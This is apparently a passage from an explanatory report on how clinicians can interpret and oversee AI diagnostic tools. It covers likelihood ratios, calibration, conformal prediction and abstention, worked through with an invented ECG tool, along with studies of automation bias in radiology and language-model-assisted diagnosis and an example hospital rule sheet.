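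Unfamiliar diseases are harder to detect than unfamiliar images. *Enhancing ECG Classification Robustness with Lightweight Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Filters* (2025) left one type of heart disease out of the training data and tested whether filters would recognise it as new. The best filters reached an AUC of 0.81 for thickened heart muscle. For heart attacks, one method scored 0.52, which is close to guessing, probably because other diseases in the training data produce similar tracings. Stricter filters helped only up to a point, after which they rejected so many ordinary ECGs that accuracy fell.

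Detecting an unusual input is also different from detecting a wrong answer. According to *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024), methods based on the model's internal features are typically better at detecting unusual inputs, while those based on its confidence are typically better at detecting errors. A hospital may therefore want both, and *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) makes a similar case for brain-wave recordings.

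A detector cannot pick up information that is missing from the recording. It may classify a pregnant woman's ECG as ordinary, but the better of the two ECG models tested in obstetric patients missed more than a third of cases, so the physician has to notice the pregnancy herself.

If the tool was not tested on this kind of patient or recording, its predictive values do not apply. A positive result may still be a reason to order a harmless test, but a negative one should not reassure anyone.

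### Turning the message into a probability

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result should change the physician's estimate. It is the share of patients with the condition who get that result, divided by the share of patients without the condition who get it.

Positive likelihood ratio = sensitivity / (1 − specificity) = 0.85 / 0.15 = 5.67

Negative likelihood ratio = (1 − sensitivity) / specificity = 0.15 / 0.85 = 0.18

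To use the invented tool's figures, the physician converts her starting estimate, the prior probability, into odds, multiplies by the ratio, and converts the result back to a probability. For the breathless woman, a prior of 30% gives odds of 0.30 / 0.70, or 0.43. A positive message raises the odds to 0.43 × 5.67 = 2.43, which is a probability of 2.43 / 3.43, or 71%.

| Patient | Chance before the result | After a positive message | After a negative message |
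|---|---|---|---|
| Man with a routine ECG | 3% | 15% | 0.5% |
| Breathless woman | 30% | 71% | 7% |

After a negative result, the woman still has a 7% chance of having a weak heart, more than twice the man's chance before he had any result. A physician who reads "negative" as "no weak heart" would be wrong for one in 14 women like her.

The obvious weakness is the 30%, which is a judgment. The hospital can help by counting how many earlier patients with the same complaint turned out to have a weak heart. The physician can also try a range of starting estimates. If the physician thinks the woman's chance is between 20% and 40%, a positive result raises it to between 59% and 79%, and she needs an echocardiogram at either end of that range.

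The formula uses fixed ratios, but the hospital measured them mostly in people without symptoms. They may differ in sicker patients, whose other diseases can cause the tool to make errors. If the local test included enough breathless patients, the physician should use the figures for that group.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The calculation works only if the starting estimate and the tool's result rest on different evidence. Suppose the physician begins at 10%, sees signs of an old heart attack on the ECG and raises her estimate to 30%. The tool has analysed the same ECG. If she now multiplies the odds by 5.67 and gets 71%, she has probably counted the old heart attack twice.

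The error can be large. Suppose that among patients with this sign, the hypothetical tool flags 95% of those with weak hearts and 60% of those without, because the sign tends to set it off. The likelihood ratio in this group is only 0.95 / 0.60, or 1.58, so a positive result raises a 30% probability of a weak heart to about 40%.

The physician can avoid most of this by basing her starting estimate on information the tool did not have, such as the swollen ankles and the patient's history, and leaving the ECG to the tool. She therefore needs to know the tool's inputs. Some tools also use age, sex or blood results, and a sepsis tool that processes the whole record may already have used nearly everything she knows.

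A tool that displays a probability needs different handling, because its figure already accounts for how common the condition was in the patients used to set it. If the invented tool displays 15% for a patient from a group in which 3% have weak hearts, the physician should not combine it with the 3% again. If it displays 15% for the breathless woman, whose starting chance is 30%, the figure is too low. The physician can correct it by multiplying its odds by the ratio of the two starting odds (0.43 / 0.031, or about 14), which again gives a probability of 71%.

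### Why a high confidence score may mislead

Many models also produce a confidence score. The chest X-ray product in *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* (Damar and Yaman, 2026) gives each finding a score from 1 to 100 and classifies any score above 50 as positive. Physicians can read a score of 91 as a 91% chance of disease only if somebody has tested the tool's calibration on similar patients.

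Raw scores are often too extreme because training pushes a model's score for the correct answer towards 1. In a large model, this can continue even on cases it has practically memorised. The model then gives similarly extreme scores to new patients, for whom it is wrong more often.

The model also has to divide its confidence among only the diagnoses in its training data. *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection* describes this problem in software that identifies tumours from chemical marks on their DNA. A tumour of a type absent from the training data can still get a confident label, which must be wrong.

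A language model's confidence may also be a poor guide to whether its diagnosis is correct. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) found no association between the model's confidence and its diagnostic accuracy in a primary care clinic, although its confidence rose as each conversation went on.

There is also no obviously better score to replace the raw one. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) compared nine scores on six medical datasets, and none consistently beat the simplest, the model's own top probability. Navarro-Ballester (2026) writes in *Bridging the validation gap in artificial intelligence in radiology* that products in clinical use often express uncertainty only through simplified outputs such as confidence scores. American ECG tools of the kind discussed here may not show the physician any number.

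### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers, with a mathematical guarantee about how often the set contains the right one. Hospitals can add it to a finished model without retraining. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* (Hagos, Suutala and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a model that sorts images of cells from cervical smears into normal, low-grade change, high-grade change or artefact.

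Suppose a laboratory wants sets that contain the right answer 90% of the time, and it has 99 images with known answers that the model has never seen. In the simplest version, it takes these steps:

1. It runs the model on each of the 99 images and notes the probability the model gave to the correct answer.
2. It subtracts that probability from 1 to get an error score. If the model gave the correct answer 0.95, the score is 0.05.
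3. It sorts the 99 scores from smallest to largest and takes the 90th as the cut-off. The rule is 0.90 × (99 + 1) = 90.
4. For a new image, it keeps every answer whose own error score is at or below the cut-off.

Suppose the 90th score is 0.80. The laboratory then keeps every answer that the model gives a probability of at least 0.20. If a new image gets 0.55 for low-grade change, 0.30 for high-grade, 0.10 for normal and 0.05 for artefact, the set is "low-grade or high-grade".

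The guarantee holds because, if the new image comes from the same source as the other 99, its true error score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. In 90 of those places, the score is no larger than the cut-off, so the right answer is in the set. This works even with a poor model, although the sets will be large and unhelpful.

The 90% is an average over all the sets of 99 images that the laboratory might have used for calibration. In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) point out that in practice a hospital will calibrate once and then use the same cut-off for many patients. In their test on images of colon tissue, 19% of calibration sets with 10 cases gave a coverage below 85%, a shortfall that disappeared with 200 cases. With 99 cases, the true coverage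 would usually be between about 83% and 95%.

The coverage guarantee also averages over all patients, which is more dangerous. Suppose the invented ECG tool displayed prediction sets for 10,000 people. If the right answer were in the set for 8,925 of the 9,700 people without a weak heart but only 75 of the 300 with one, coverage would be 90%. The tool would meet its guarantee while wrongly ruling out a weak heart in 225 of those 300 people. The smear study had a similar imbalance, with only 52 of its 1,441 calibration images showing high-grade change.

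A developer can set a separate cut-off for people with weak hearts, but finding 99 of them takes about 3,300 patients. Even then, the 90% figure is an average over patients of different ages, with and without breathlessness, so the chance that the set contains the right answer may be far from 90% for any one patient.

Hagos and colleagues found that the sets poorly matched the labels of four experts. Some included implausible answers, and others left out answers that experts had chosen. The sets were better at identifying ambiguous images than images unlike the training data, so they do not replace a check for unusual inputs.

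*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that it isn't clear how a person should best use a conformal set. The safest use is probably a modest one, such as the one *Tuberculosis Screening from Cough Audio* suggests, which is to treat a set containing both "tuberculosis" and "no tuberculosis" as a reason to retest or confirm. A set with one answer deserves more caution than it seems to need, because the guarantee does not mean that single answers are right 90% of the time.

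### When the tool withholds an answer

Some tools go a step further and abstain, referring cases they are likely to get wrong to a clinician instead of giving an answer. The best-known medical example is CoDoC, which Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) built to work on top of an existing tool (*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*).

CoDoC learns from past cases that include the AI tool's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis. For each range of scores, it estimates whether the tool or the clinician is more often right, and it defers to the clinician where the clinician does better. This is better than deferring whenever the tool is unsure, because the clinician may be no more accurate on those cases.

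The researchers tested CoDoC on stored mammograms from 25,856 British women. Two readers, with a third to settle disagreements, had a sensitivity of 67.6% and a specificity of 96.1%. When CoDoC decided which mammograms to send to them, sensitivity was 68.3% and specificity was 96.9%, and the readers had 66% less work. The abstract claims 25% fewer false positives, but these specificities imply a reduction of about 20%. For tuberculosis on chest X-rays, CoDoC improved specificity with three of five commercial tools. With the other two, no method of using the confidence score to decide when to defer to clinicians could have produced a significant improvement.

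Google DeepMind (2023) calls the settings of this work "hypothetical". The researchers combined opinions that clinicians had already given, so they assumed that a clinician would read a deferred case exactly as she would have without AI.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in nine American states. The patients had acute respiratory failure, as in the team's earlier experiment with biased predictions, and the clinicians chose treatments for up to three causes at once. They first worked alone. Then some saw all the AI's predictions, while for others the AI hid its wrong predictions and displayed a message that it deferred to them. The following figures are for the diagnoses on which the AI was usually wrong:

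| | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | AI abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were right | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the wrong predictions removed the extra overtreatment but none of the extra undertreatment. Clinicians missed about as many needed treatments when the AI abstained as when it showed a wrong prediction. They may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the disease was absent, even though they had all ticked a box confirming that it did not mean this. The AI still displayed its other predictions for the same patient, which may have drawn attention to those diagnoses.

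This was a survey with written cases, and the researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. A real tool would not have those diagnoses, so it would leave some wrong predictions on the screen. Missed treatments rose by 2 percentage points among clinicians who had used decision support before and by 13 among the rest, so training might help. But that comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group also contained more physicians and older clinicians.

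The invented ECG tool shows why silence should not reassure. In the local test, 1,440 patients were in the two middle groups, with average predicted risks of 10% and 25%. If the tool withheld its answer for them, the results would be:

| Message from the invented tool | Patients | Weak hearts | Chance of a weak heart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 270 | 112 | 41% |
| No answer | 1,440 | 143 | 10% |
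| Negative | 8,290 | 45 | 0.5% |

Positive messages are now right 41% of the time, up from 15%. But nearly half of all patients with weak hearts get no answer, and a patient who gets no answer is three times as likely as the average patient to have a weak heart. A hospital that uses such a tool should find out how likely a weak heart is among patients who get no answer and display that figure next to the message.

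Abstention also doesn't help the 45 patients with false negative messages, because the tool is most certain about those cases. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) reports this pattern in models that predict 25 conditions in intensive care. The models often performed worse when they dropped their most uncertain predictions. For the main model, the AUC was 0.739 on all cases and averaged 0.705 across different levels of abstention. The models were often confidently wrong about rare conditions, even though their calibration looked good on the usual average measure. Giving rare conditions more weight in training raised the average AUC under abstention to 0.764, so the problem is at least partly fixable.

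The physician also needs to know why the tool has abstained. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) distinguishes two responses available to language models: requesting more information about the patient and handing the case to a clinician. The same distinction is useful for an ECG. The physician should repeat a noisy recording. But if the recording is clean and the score is borderline, a second ECG will probably be borderline too, so the patient needs an echocardiogram.

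### Choosing a confirmatory test

The best way to settle a result that nobody can check by eye is to test for the condition with a different kind of measurement. An echocardiogram shows the heart moving, so whatever caused an error in the ECG tool is unlikely to affect the echocardiogram too. In *Prospective Multi-Site Validation of AI to Detect Tuberculosis and Chest X-Ray Abnormalities*, the AI read X-rays, while the study used a rapid genetic test (GeneXpert) and cultures to look for the bacteria themselves, which is much stronger evidence than a second X-ray would have been.

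A quick test may not be enough to rule out a condition that the physician strongly suspects. Suppose an emergency physician can do a brief bedside ultrasound with a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. The breathless woman has a 71% chance of a weak heart after a positive ECG message. If the bedside scan looks normal, her chance is still 21%, so she needs the full echocardiogram. For the man with the routine ECG, a normal bedside scan would lower the chance from 15% to about 2%.

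Some confirmatory tests can hurt the patient. A needle biopsy of a lung nodule can collapse the lung, so when the chance of cancer is low, a physician may prefer to repeat the scan in a few months. She should also consider whether the test result could change the treatment, because if it couldn't, the test can't help the patient.

### A second reader or a second model

When no confirmatory test is available, a second opinion may help, provided it is independent. A colleague who has seen the AI's answer may repeat it, so she should form her opinion before seeing it.

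Damar and Yaman measured what an independent reader adds. An emergency physician read chest X-rays from 920 patients without seeing the AI's results, and CT scans were the reference standard for eight kinds of finding. The physician found 62% of the abnormalities and the AI found 73%. Counting a finding as present if either reported it raised sensitivity to 90% but lowered specificity to 90%, from 97% for the AI alone. Counting it only if both reported it raised specificity to 99.5% but lowered sensitivity to 45%.

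The AI's and the physician's errors seem to have been nearly independent. The AI missed 27% of abnormalities and the physician missed 38%, so if their errors were independent, both would miss the same abnormality 10.3% of the time (0.27 × 0.38). The observed figure was 10.0%. This is encouraging, but the true overlap may be larger, because all the patients had CT scans, and physicians may have been less likely to order one when neither they nor the AI saw anything on the X-ray.

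Two weak readers will also miss many of the same findings, even if their errors are independent. The physician missed two thirds of lung nodules and masses and the AI missed more than a third, which is the main reason they both missed the same 22%. For the ECG message, a second physician would add even less.

A second AI model can read the same tracing, but its errors are much less likely to be independent. Suppose the hospital buys another ECG tool that also misses 15% of weak hearts. The share that both tools miss is:

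Missed by both = share missed by the first × share of those that the second also misses

If the errors are independent, the second tool misses 15% of the cases the first one missed, so both tools miss 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25%, or about 7 of the 300 weak hearts. If the second tool misses half of the cases the first one missed, both miss 7.5%, or about 22. If it misses exactly the same patients as the first, both miss 15%, and the second tool finds no additional cases.

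Two tools are likely to miss some of the same patients, because their developers may have trained on similar patients with similar labels, and some weak hearts may show few signs on any ECG. Asking the same language model twice is an even weaker check. A hospital can measure the overlap by running both tools on the patients from its local test and counting the cases that both miss.

If both tools have a specificity of 85% and make independent errors, sending everyone flagged by either one for an echocardiogram would raise the number of false alarms from 1,455 to about 2,690. About half the patients flagged by both would have the condition. But if the second tool merely repeats the first, its positive result adds no information, and the patient's chance of having the condition is still 15%.

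### When the physician and the tool disagree

Physicians are not very good at judging when to accept a model's advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions alone and then with a language model. They took the model's advice 64% of the time when they had been wrong and it was right, and rejected it 65% of the time when they had been right and it was wrong. Supporting citations made them accept more advice, both right and wrong, and their rate of rejecting wrong advice fell from 92% to 35%.

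A disagreement with the AI can at least prompt a second look. Staff in *Implementing computer‑aided detection for TB active case finding*, a study in Manila, said they examined patients more thoroughly when they and the software differed. The breast screening programme in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* requires two or three senior readers to look at a woman's mammogram again if only the AI recommends recalling her. Looking again works for images, but physicians have to check the ECG message with a test.

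The decision to test depends on the harms more than on who is right. If a test does little harm, it is worth doing even when the condition is unlikely:

Test when the chance of the condition > harm of the test / harm of missing a case

Suppose the hospital considers one missed weak heart as bad as 25 unnecessary echocardiograms. The threshold for ordering an echocardiogram is then 1 / 25, or 4%. It would be higher for a biopsy, and lower if a missed case could kill the patient that night. The numbers are rough, but writing them down makes people state their assumptions.

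The physician can then settle a disagreement in four steps:

1. She estimates the chance of the condition without the tool's result and again with it.
2. If both estimates are on the same side of the threshold, the disagreement doesn't affect whether to test.
3. If a positive result lifts the chance above the threshold, she orders the test. If only a negative result takes it below, she still orders the test, unless a trial has shown that it is safe to skip it.
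4. If treatment can't wait for the test, she chooses one that would be acceptable whichever of them is right, and arranges the test at the same time.

The third step deliberately treats positive and negative results differently. A false positive usually leads to an unnecessary test, but a false negative can leave a disease untreated, possibly without anyone finding out.

The man with the routine ECG is the non-urgent case. The invented tool gives a positive result, but the physician finds nothing wrong with him and doubts it. The result raises his chance of having the condition from 3%, just below the threshold, to 15%. Her doubt is reasonable but doesn't justify skipping a harmless scan, so she orders an echocardiogram for the next few weeks and starts no heart drugs in the meantime.

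Now suppose the breathless woman arrives at the emergency department struggling for air, and the tool's message is negative. The message lowers the physician's estimate of the chance of a weak heart from 30% to 7%. Because a missed case could be fatal within hours, the physician sets the threshold for ordering an ultrasound at 1%. Both estimates are above that, so the patient needs an ultrasound now. The message also covers only low ejection fraction, and heart failure can occur without it.

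The physician gives oxygen without waiting for the scan and avoids drugs that would be dangerous if the heart were weak. If the bedside ultrasound looks normal, the chance of a weak heart falls from 7% to about 0.8%, and the full echocardiogram can wait until morning while she looks for another cause.

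## Setting rules for when clinicians should rely on the tool

A physician who works through the odds can decide sensibly how to respond to a negative ECG message, but few clinicians have time to do that for every patient. A hospital can work through most of the odds beforehand and give clinicians rules. To write useful rules, it needs to know what clinicians do with AI results when they have no rules.

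### How three radiology departments used AI

*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) describes ten months of observing radiologists at a large American teaching hospital. One department looked for lung cancer on CT scans, another looked for breast cancer on mammograms, and a third estimated children's bone age from hand X-rays. In all three, the radiologists formed an opinion before they considered the AI's result. In most of the cases the researchers saw, the AI's result differed from the radiologist's opinion, and none of the tools gave reasons for its results.

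Only the lung readers regularly used the results. When the software marked a spot they had not reported, they zoomed in on it, scrolled through the neighbouring slices, changed the contrast and looked at the patient's older scans before deciding whether to change their report. In one case the software marked three possible nodules that a radiologist had not reported. After examining them, he added two to his report and rejected the third.

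This questioning took extra time from people who were already overworked, but they thought it worthwhile because the software occasionally found a real nodule they had overlooked. The breast readers had less time. They saw over 100 patients a day, spent less than three minutes on each, and mostly dismissed the AI's marks after a quick look.

The bone age readers rechecked the same X-ray and textbook pictures, which rarely changed their minds. Their software gave ages such as 11 years and 8 months, but the textbook goes up in whole years, so they could not tell where the extra precision came from. Lebovitz and colleagues write that radiologists in the breast and bone age departments either ignored the AI or accepted it without much reflection, but in nearly all the cases they describe, the radiologists ignored it.

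The lung readers' habit seems the best of the three, though the study cannot show that their patients were better off. It also depended on having more to look at, since a CT scan has hundreds of slices and there is often an older scan for comparison. A physician who receives a positive ECG message is more like the bone age readers, who could only look at the same picture again.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that users are more likely to defer to an algorithm as its output becomes harder to verify. In the survey for *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, 43 of 57 acute-care clinicians said they would trust AI for a stable patient, but only 25 would for a critically ill one. It is sensible to be more careful when more is at stake, but clinicians cannot judge how accurate a tool is from how ill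 the patient is or how hard the output is to check.

### Wrong advice on mammograms

In experiments, radiologists have often followed AI advice on mammograms when it was wrong. *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assigned mammograms to BI-RADS categories, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting the categories, but the product did not exist. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

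*Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review, gives the results by experience:

| Radiologists | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Both columns show results with a suggestion on the screen, so the gap between them includes any help from the right suggestions as well as the harm from the wrong ones. Experience seems to have made the radiologists somewhat less likely to be misled, but the most experienced group had only five people.

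Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, used a real AI product and, apparently, errors it had actually made. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI while the researchers tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same mammograms with AI. The researchers had deliberately included many AI errors: 14 missed cancers and 14 false alarms.

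The median reader found 71% (10 of 14) of the cancers that the AI had missed when reading without the AI, but only 39% when reading with it. With the AI, readers' eyes also stopped slightly less often on these images (0.44 fixations per second versus 0.47). They seem to have searched less thoroughly when the AI had marked nothing suspicious.

Readers correctly cleared 21% of the women the AI wrongly flagged when they read alone, and 39% when they could see the AI's marks. If readers had simply copied the AI, this figure should have fallen. Perhaps they were less inclined to recall anyone in the second round, which always came with AI. That would also explain some of the cancers they missed. But Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the readers' eye movements changed only on the cases the AI got wrong, which suggests that the AI did affect them. The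 readers also had little experience working with AI.

The third experiment, by Pesapane and colleagues, appears in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive*. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers secretly moved 30% of the AI's recommendations up or down by one category. When the radiologists saw the altered advice before making their own reading, they followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%). When they saw it afterwards, they changed a correct reading to match it in 61 of 180 (33.9%). Heat maps roughly halved both rates, a better result than most experiments on explanations have found. However, the radiologists saw the heat maps only in their last round.

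### What these error rates cannot show

The AI's advice was wrong in 30% of the test cases in Dratsch's experiment, 47% in the NHS experiment and at least 30% in Pesapane's. Researchers include this much wrong advice so that they can observe enough of it with few readers. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a trial with far more readings, the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, or 2.3%.

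The experiments therefore cannot show how often AI misleads radiologists in practice, or whether it does more harm than good. Suppose Dratsch's inexperienced radiologists kept the same accuracy on each kind of case while the AI's error rate changed:

Overall accuracy = share of right suggestions × 79.7% + share of wrong suggestions × 19.8%

If 30% of the tool's suggestions were wrong, clinicians would choose the correct category 61.7% of the time. If 2.3% were wrong, they would choose it 78.3% of the time.

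However, their accuracy on each kind of case would probably change. A radiologist who often sees errors may become suspicious, but if she sees only one in 50 cases, she may stop looking for them. The experiments could therefore underestimate how readily she would follow a wrong result in practice.

### Advice from language models

In randomised trials, physicians with access to a language model have often done better than those without, but they are also vulnerable to its mistakes. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper about testing these models, summarises the main trials. In 2025, Goh and colleagues found that physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer. In 2026, Everett and colleagues found that AI improved diagnosis whether physicians used it for a first or second opinion. Physicians with AI did not clearly do better than the AI alone in either trial.

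*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of how wrong AI advice affects physicians' diagnostic reasoning. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI each worked through six fictitious cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT. The trial randomly assigned some to error-free advice and others to advice with serious errors inserted. About 70% of the physicians in each group consulted it, and those exposed to the errors had significantly lower scores for diagnostic reasoning. A general course and the freedom not to use the tool were therefore not enough to protect them from its errors.

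Physicians can gain more from a tool's correct advice than they lose from its wrong advice. The 46 physicians in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* answered 70.8% of questions correctly on their own and 82.6% after seeing the model's answer and citations. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The study had no comparison group that reconsidered its answers without the model, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look. A hospital would want rules that keep most of the corrections and prevent some of the new errors.

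### Why telling physicians to calibrate their trust did not help

The simplest rule would be to tell physicians to consider whether the AI is right. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* (Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu, 2024) tested this in Japan with 20 written cases based on real patients who had answered questions on a tablet before seeing a doctor. The software had turned each patient's answers into a medical history and a list of ten possible diagnoses, which included the correct one in half of the cases.

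Twenty physicians read the histories and the AI's lists, and had three minutes per case to name up to three diagnoses. A computer randomly assigned ten of them to also judge, yes or no, whether the correct diagnosis was on the AI's list for each case.

The physicians who did the exercise got an average of 8.3 of the 20 cases right (41.5%), and those who did not got 9.2 (46%). This difference could be due to chance. But even the upper end of the confidence interval is a benefit of less than one case out of 20, and the researchers had hoped for three.

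The yes-or-no answers help to explain the result:

| | Physician answered yes | Physician answered no |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis on the AI's list | 87 | 13 |
| Correct diagnosis missing from the list | 64 | 36 |

The physicians answered yes in 151 of 200 cases and recognised only 36 of the 100 wrong lists. Afterwards, those who had done the exercise estimated the AI's accuracy at 72.5%, compared with 45% in the other group. With so few physicians, this difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the exercise made anyone more sceptical.

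Sakamoto and colleagues suggest several reasons. The physicians had no information about how accurate the AI was, and nothing warned them when they trusted it too much. Such warnings had helped in an earlier experiment with simulated drones. A general question about whether the AI is right may also be less useful than a specific one, such as which findings do not fit the diagnosis. The physicians in the other group may have been weighing the AI's reliability anyway.

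A more basic reason is probably that a physician can tell whether the correct diagnosis is on a list only if she already has a good idea of what it is. The exercise therefore required the knowledge she lacked. Recognising the disease makes it easier both to judge the list and to make the diagnosis, which would also explain why physicians who judged the list correctly made the right diagnosis more often (54.5% compared with 20.8%). Sakamoto and colleagues instead see this difference as a sign that better calibration might improve diagnosis.

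A physician told to "consider whether the ECG message is right" also needs to know how often such messages are right and what to do next.

### Remedies that might work better

Many experts recommend that clinicians form their own view before seeing the AI's, and Pesapane's team suggests writing it down. There is little evidence that this stops them from following wrong advice. In that team's experiment, the rate of biased decisions was almost the same whether clinicians formed their own view before or after seeing the AI's. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) also began by making their own estimate of the percentage of tumour cells in a sample. In 560 assessments, AI advice led them to correct a wrong judgment about whether the percentage was above or below a 25% cut-off 29 times, and to abandon a right one 38 times. Time pressure did not make such reversals more common, though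 it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

Writing down a first view is still useful because the hospital can later compare it with the outcome. For the ECG message, that view should be an estimate based on the patient's symptoms and history, not a guess about the tracing.

Clinicians also need to see how often each type of result is wrong, which sensitivity does not show. *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage* (Kuang, Fong and colleagues, 2026) describes a clinic in Singapore that briefed its doctors on its chest X-ray tool. One doctor said the high sensitivity reassured her that an X-ray the AI reported as normal was most likely normal. Sensitivity in the local test was 93.2%, but the negative predictive value was 91.3%, so about one in 11 "normal" results was wrong. A display for the invented ECG tool could state that, of every 100 patients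 without symptoms who get a positive message, about 15 have a weak heart.

Feedback on past cases can change behaviour quickly, as it did for the radiographer who began editing AI contours far more within ten days of seeing the department's figures. Physicians using the ECG tool also need feedback on the cases it missed, and the hospital has to look for those cases.

Training with planted errors seems promising but largely untested. Dratsch's radiologists instead practiced on ten correct suggestions in a row. Trainers for the invented ECG tool would need to plant misses, because only one negative message in 184 is wrong. They would not need to plant false alarms, since about 17 in 20 positive messages are already false. The physician cannot spot a miss on the tracing, so each one should come with a description of the patient. She passes if she orders an echocardiogram for a patient described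 as breathless despite the negative message. The hospital should do this with stored cases, never with false results for current patients.

Another approach is to give the AI and the clinician separate jobs. Applied Radiology's *Reimagining AI in Radiology* (2025) reports a proposal by Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol, who think radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves. They suggest three arrangements:

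- The AI does the early work, such as gathering the patient's history, and the radiologist interprets the images.
- The radiologist makes the diagnosis, and the AI does later work, such as drafting the report.
- The AI handles routine cases alone and sends difficult ones to the radiologist.

These are proposals rather than test results. Letting AI handle routine cases alone requires the strongest evidence, because the tool has to recognise which cases are routine and its mistakes in doing so may go unnoticed.

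The Singapore clinic divided the work more cautiously. If the AI classified an X-ray as normal, the primary care doctor could look at it and act immediately. If the AI classified it as abnormal, a radiologist reported it the same day. Doctors could ask for an early report on a "normal" X-ray that worried them, or act on an "abnormal" one if they were confident. A radiologist eventually read every X-ray, and the clinic could recall patients it had sent home. Over about ten weeks in 2025, the AI classified 177 of 587 X-rays as normal. If the local test's figures held, about 15 of those were wrong, so the later reading was an important safeguard.

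### A rule sheet for the invented ECG tool

The same division suits the invented ECG tool. Its message identifies patients for echocardiograms, and the physician deals with the symptoms and treatment. A hospital could put the rules on one page:

| Question | Rule for the invented tool |
|---|---|
| Whom is it for? | Adults without known heart failure who have a resting 12-lead ECG in routine care |
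| When does it not apply? | Children, pregnant patients, smartwatch tracings, and ECGs with noise or misplaced electrodes |
| What does it detect? | An ejection fraction of 40% or less. It does not rule out other heart disease, including other kinds of heart failure. |
| How does it fail? | It misses about 15 in 100 weak hearts. In routine patients, about 85 in 100 positive messages are false alarms. |
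| Positive message, patient well | Order an echocardiogram within six weeks. Do not start heart drugs because of the message. |
| Positive message, patient has symptoms | Order an echocardiogram within days, or immediately if the patient is acutely ill. |
| Negative message, patient well | Do nothing further. Do not tell the patient that the heart is normal. |
| Negative message, patient has symptoms | Order every test you would have ordered without the tool. |
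| No message | Treat the patient as untested. Repeat the ECG if the recording is poor. |
| When may you override a positive message? | When the ECG is faulty or belongs to someone else, a recent echocardiogram already answers the question, the result could not change care, or the patient declines. Record the reason. |
| When may you override a negative message? | Whenever you suspect a weak heart. You do not need to give a reason. |
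| Whom do you tell? | Call the on-call cardiologist about an acutely ill patient. Tell the hospital's named AI lead the same day about a missed weak heart, a message in the wrong record or a failure to produce messages. |

The sheet should also include the software version, the date and the name of the person who maintains it. The six weeks and the list of exclusions are examples, and each hospital would have to set its own.

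Physicians will probably object most to the rule on positive messages, because it does not let them cancel a scan when a patient looks healthy. To see why, suppose they cancelled a third of the 1,710 scans, or 570, for that reason. If their impressions were no better than chance, they would miss about 85 weak hearts. At the 4% threshold used earlier, the cancellations would make sense only if fewer than about 23 of those 570 patients had weak hearts.

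The hospital can test whether its physicians are that good without cancelling any scans. For the first few months, it asks them to record before each echocardiogram whether they would have cancelled it. It then counts how many of the patients whose scans they would have cancelled have weak hearts. If fewer than 4% do, allowing for chance, the hospital can relax the rule.

Under the sheet's rules, physicians also need a reason to ignore a positive message, but they can ignore a negative one without a reason, because missing a weak heart is worse than doing an unnecessary scan.

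Pan, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI*, propose a more elaborate system that sorts the tasks of generative AI, such as language models, into four tiers. In the strictest tier, the AI may inform a final diagnosis or a chemotherapy dose, but the physician has to decide. In the most permissive, it may carry out steps such as scheduling follow-up within fixed rules. A task moves to a stricter tier if, for example, the patient is unstable or data are missing. They would reserve compulsory pauses and second reviews for high-risk decisions, because clinicians stop noticing constant interruptions. This is sensible, but nobody has yet tested the whole framework. Some higher-risk tasks would also require the physician to attest that she reasoned independently. For the ECG message, she can honestly attest that she followed the right steps, but not that the message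 is correct.

### What human oversight can demand

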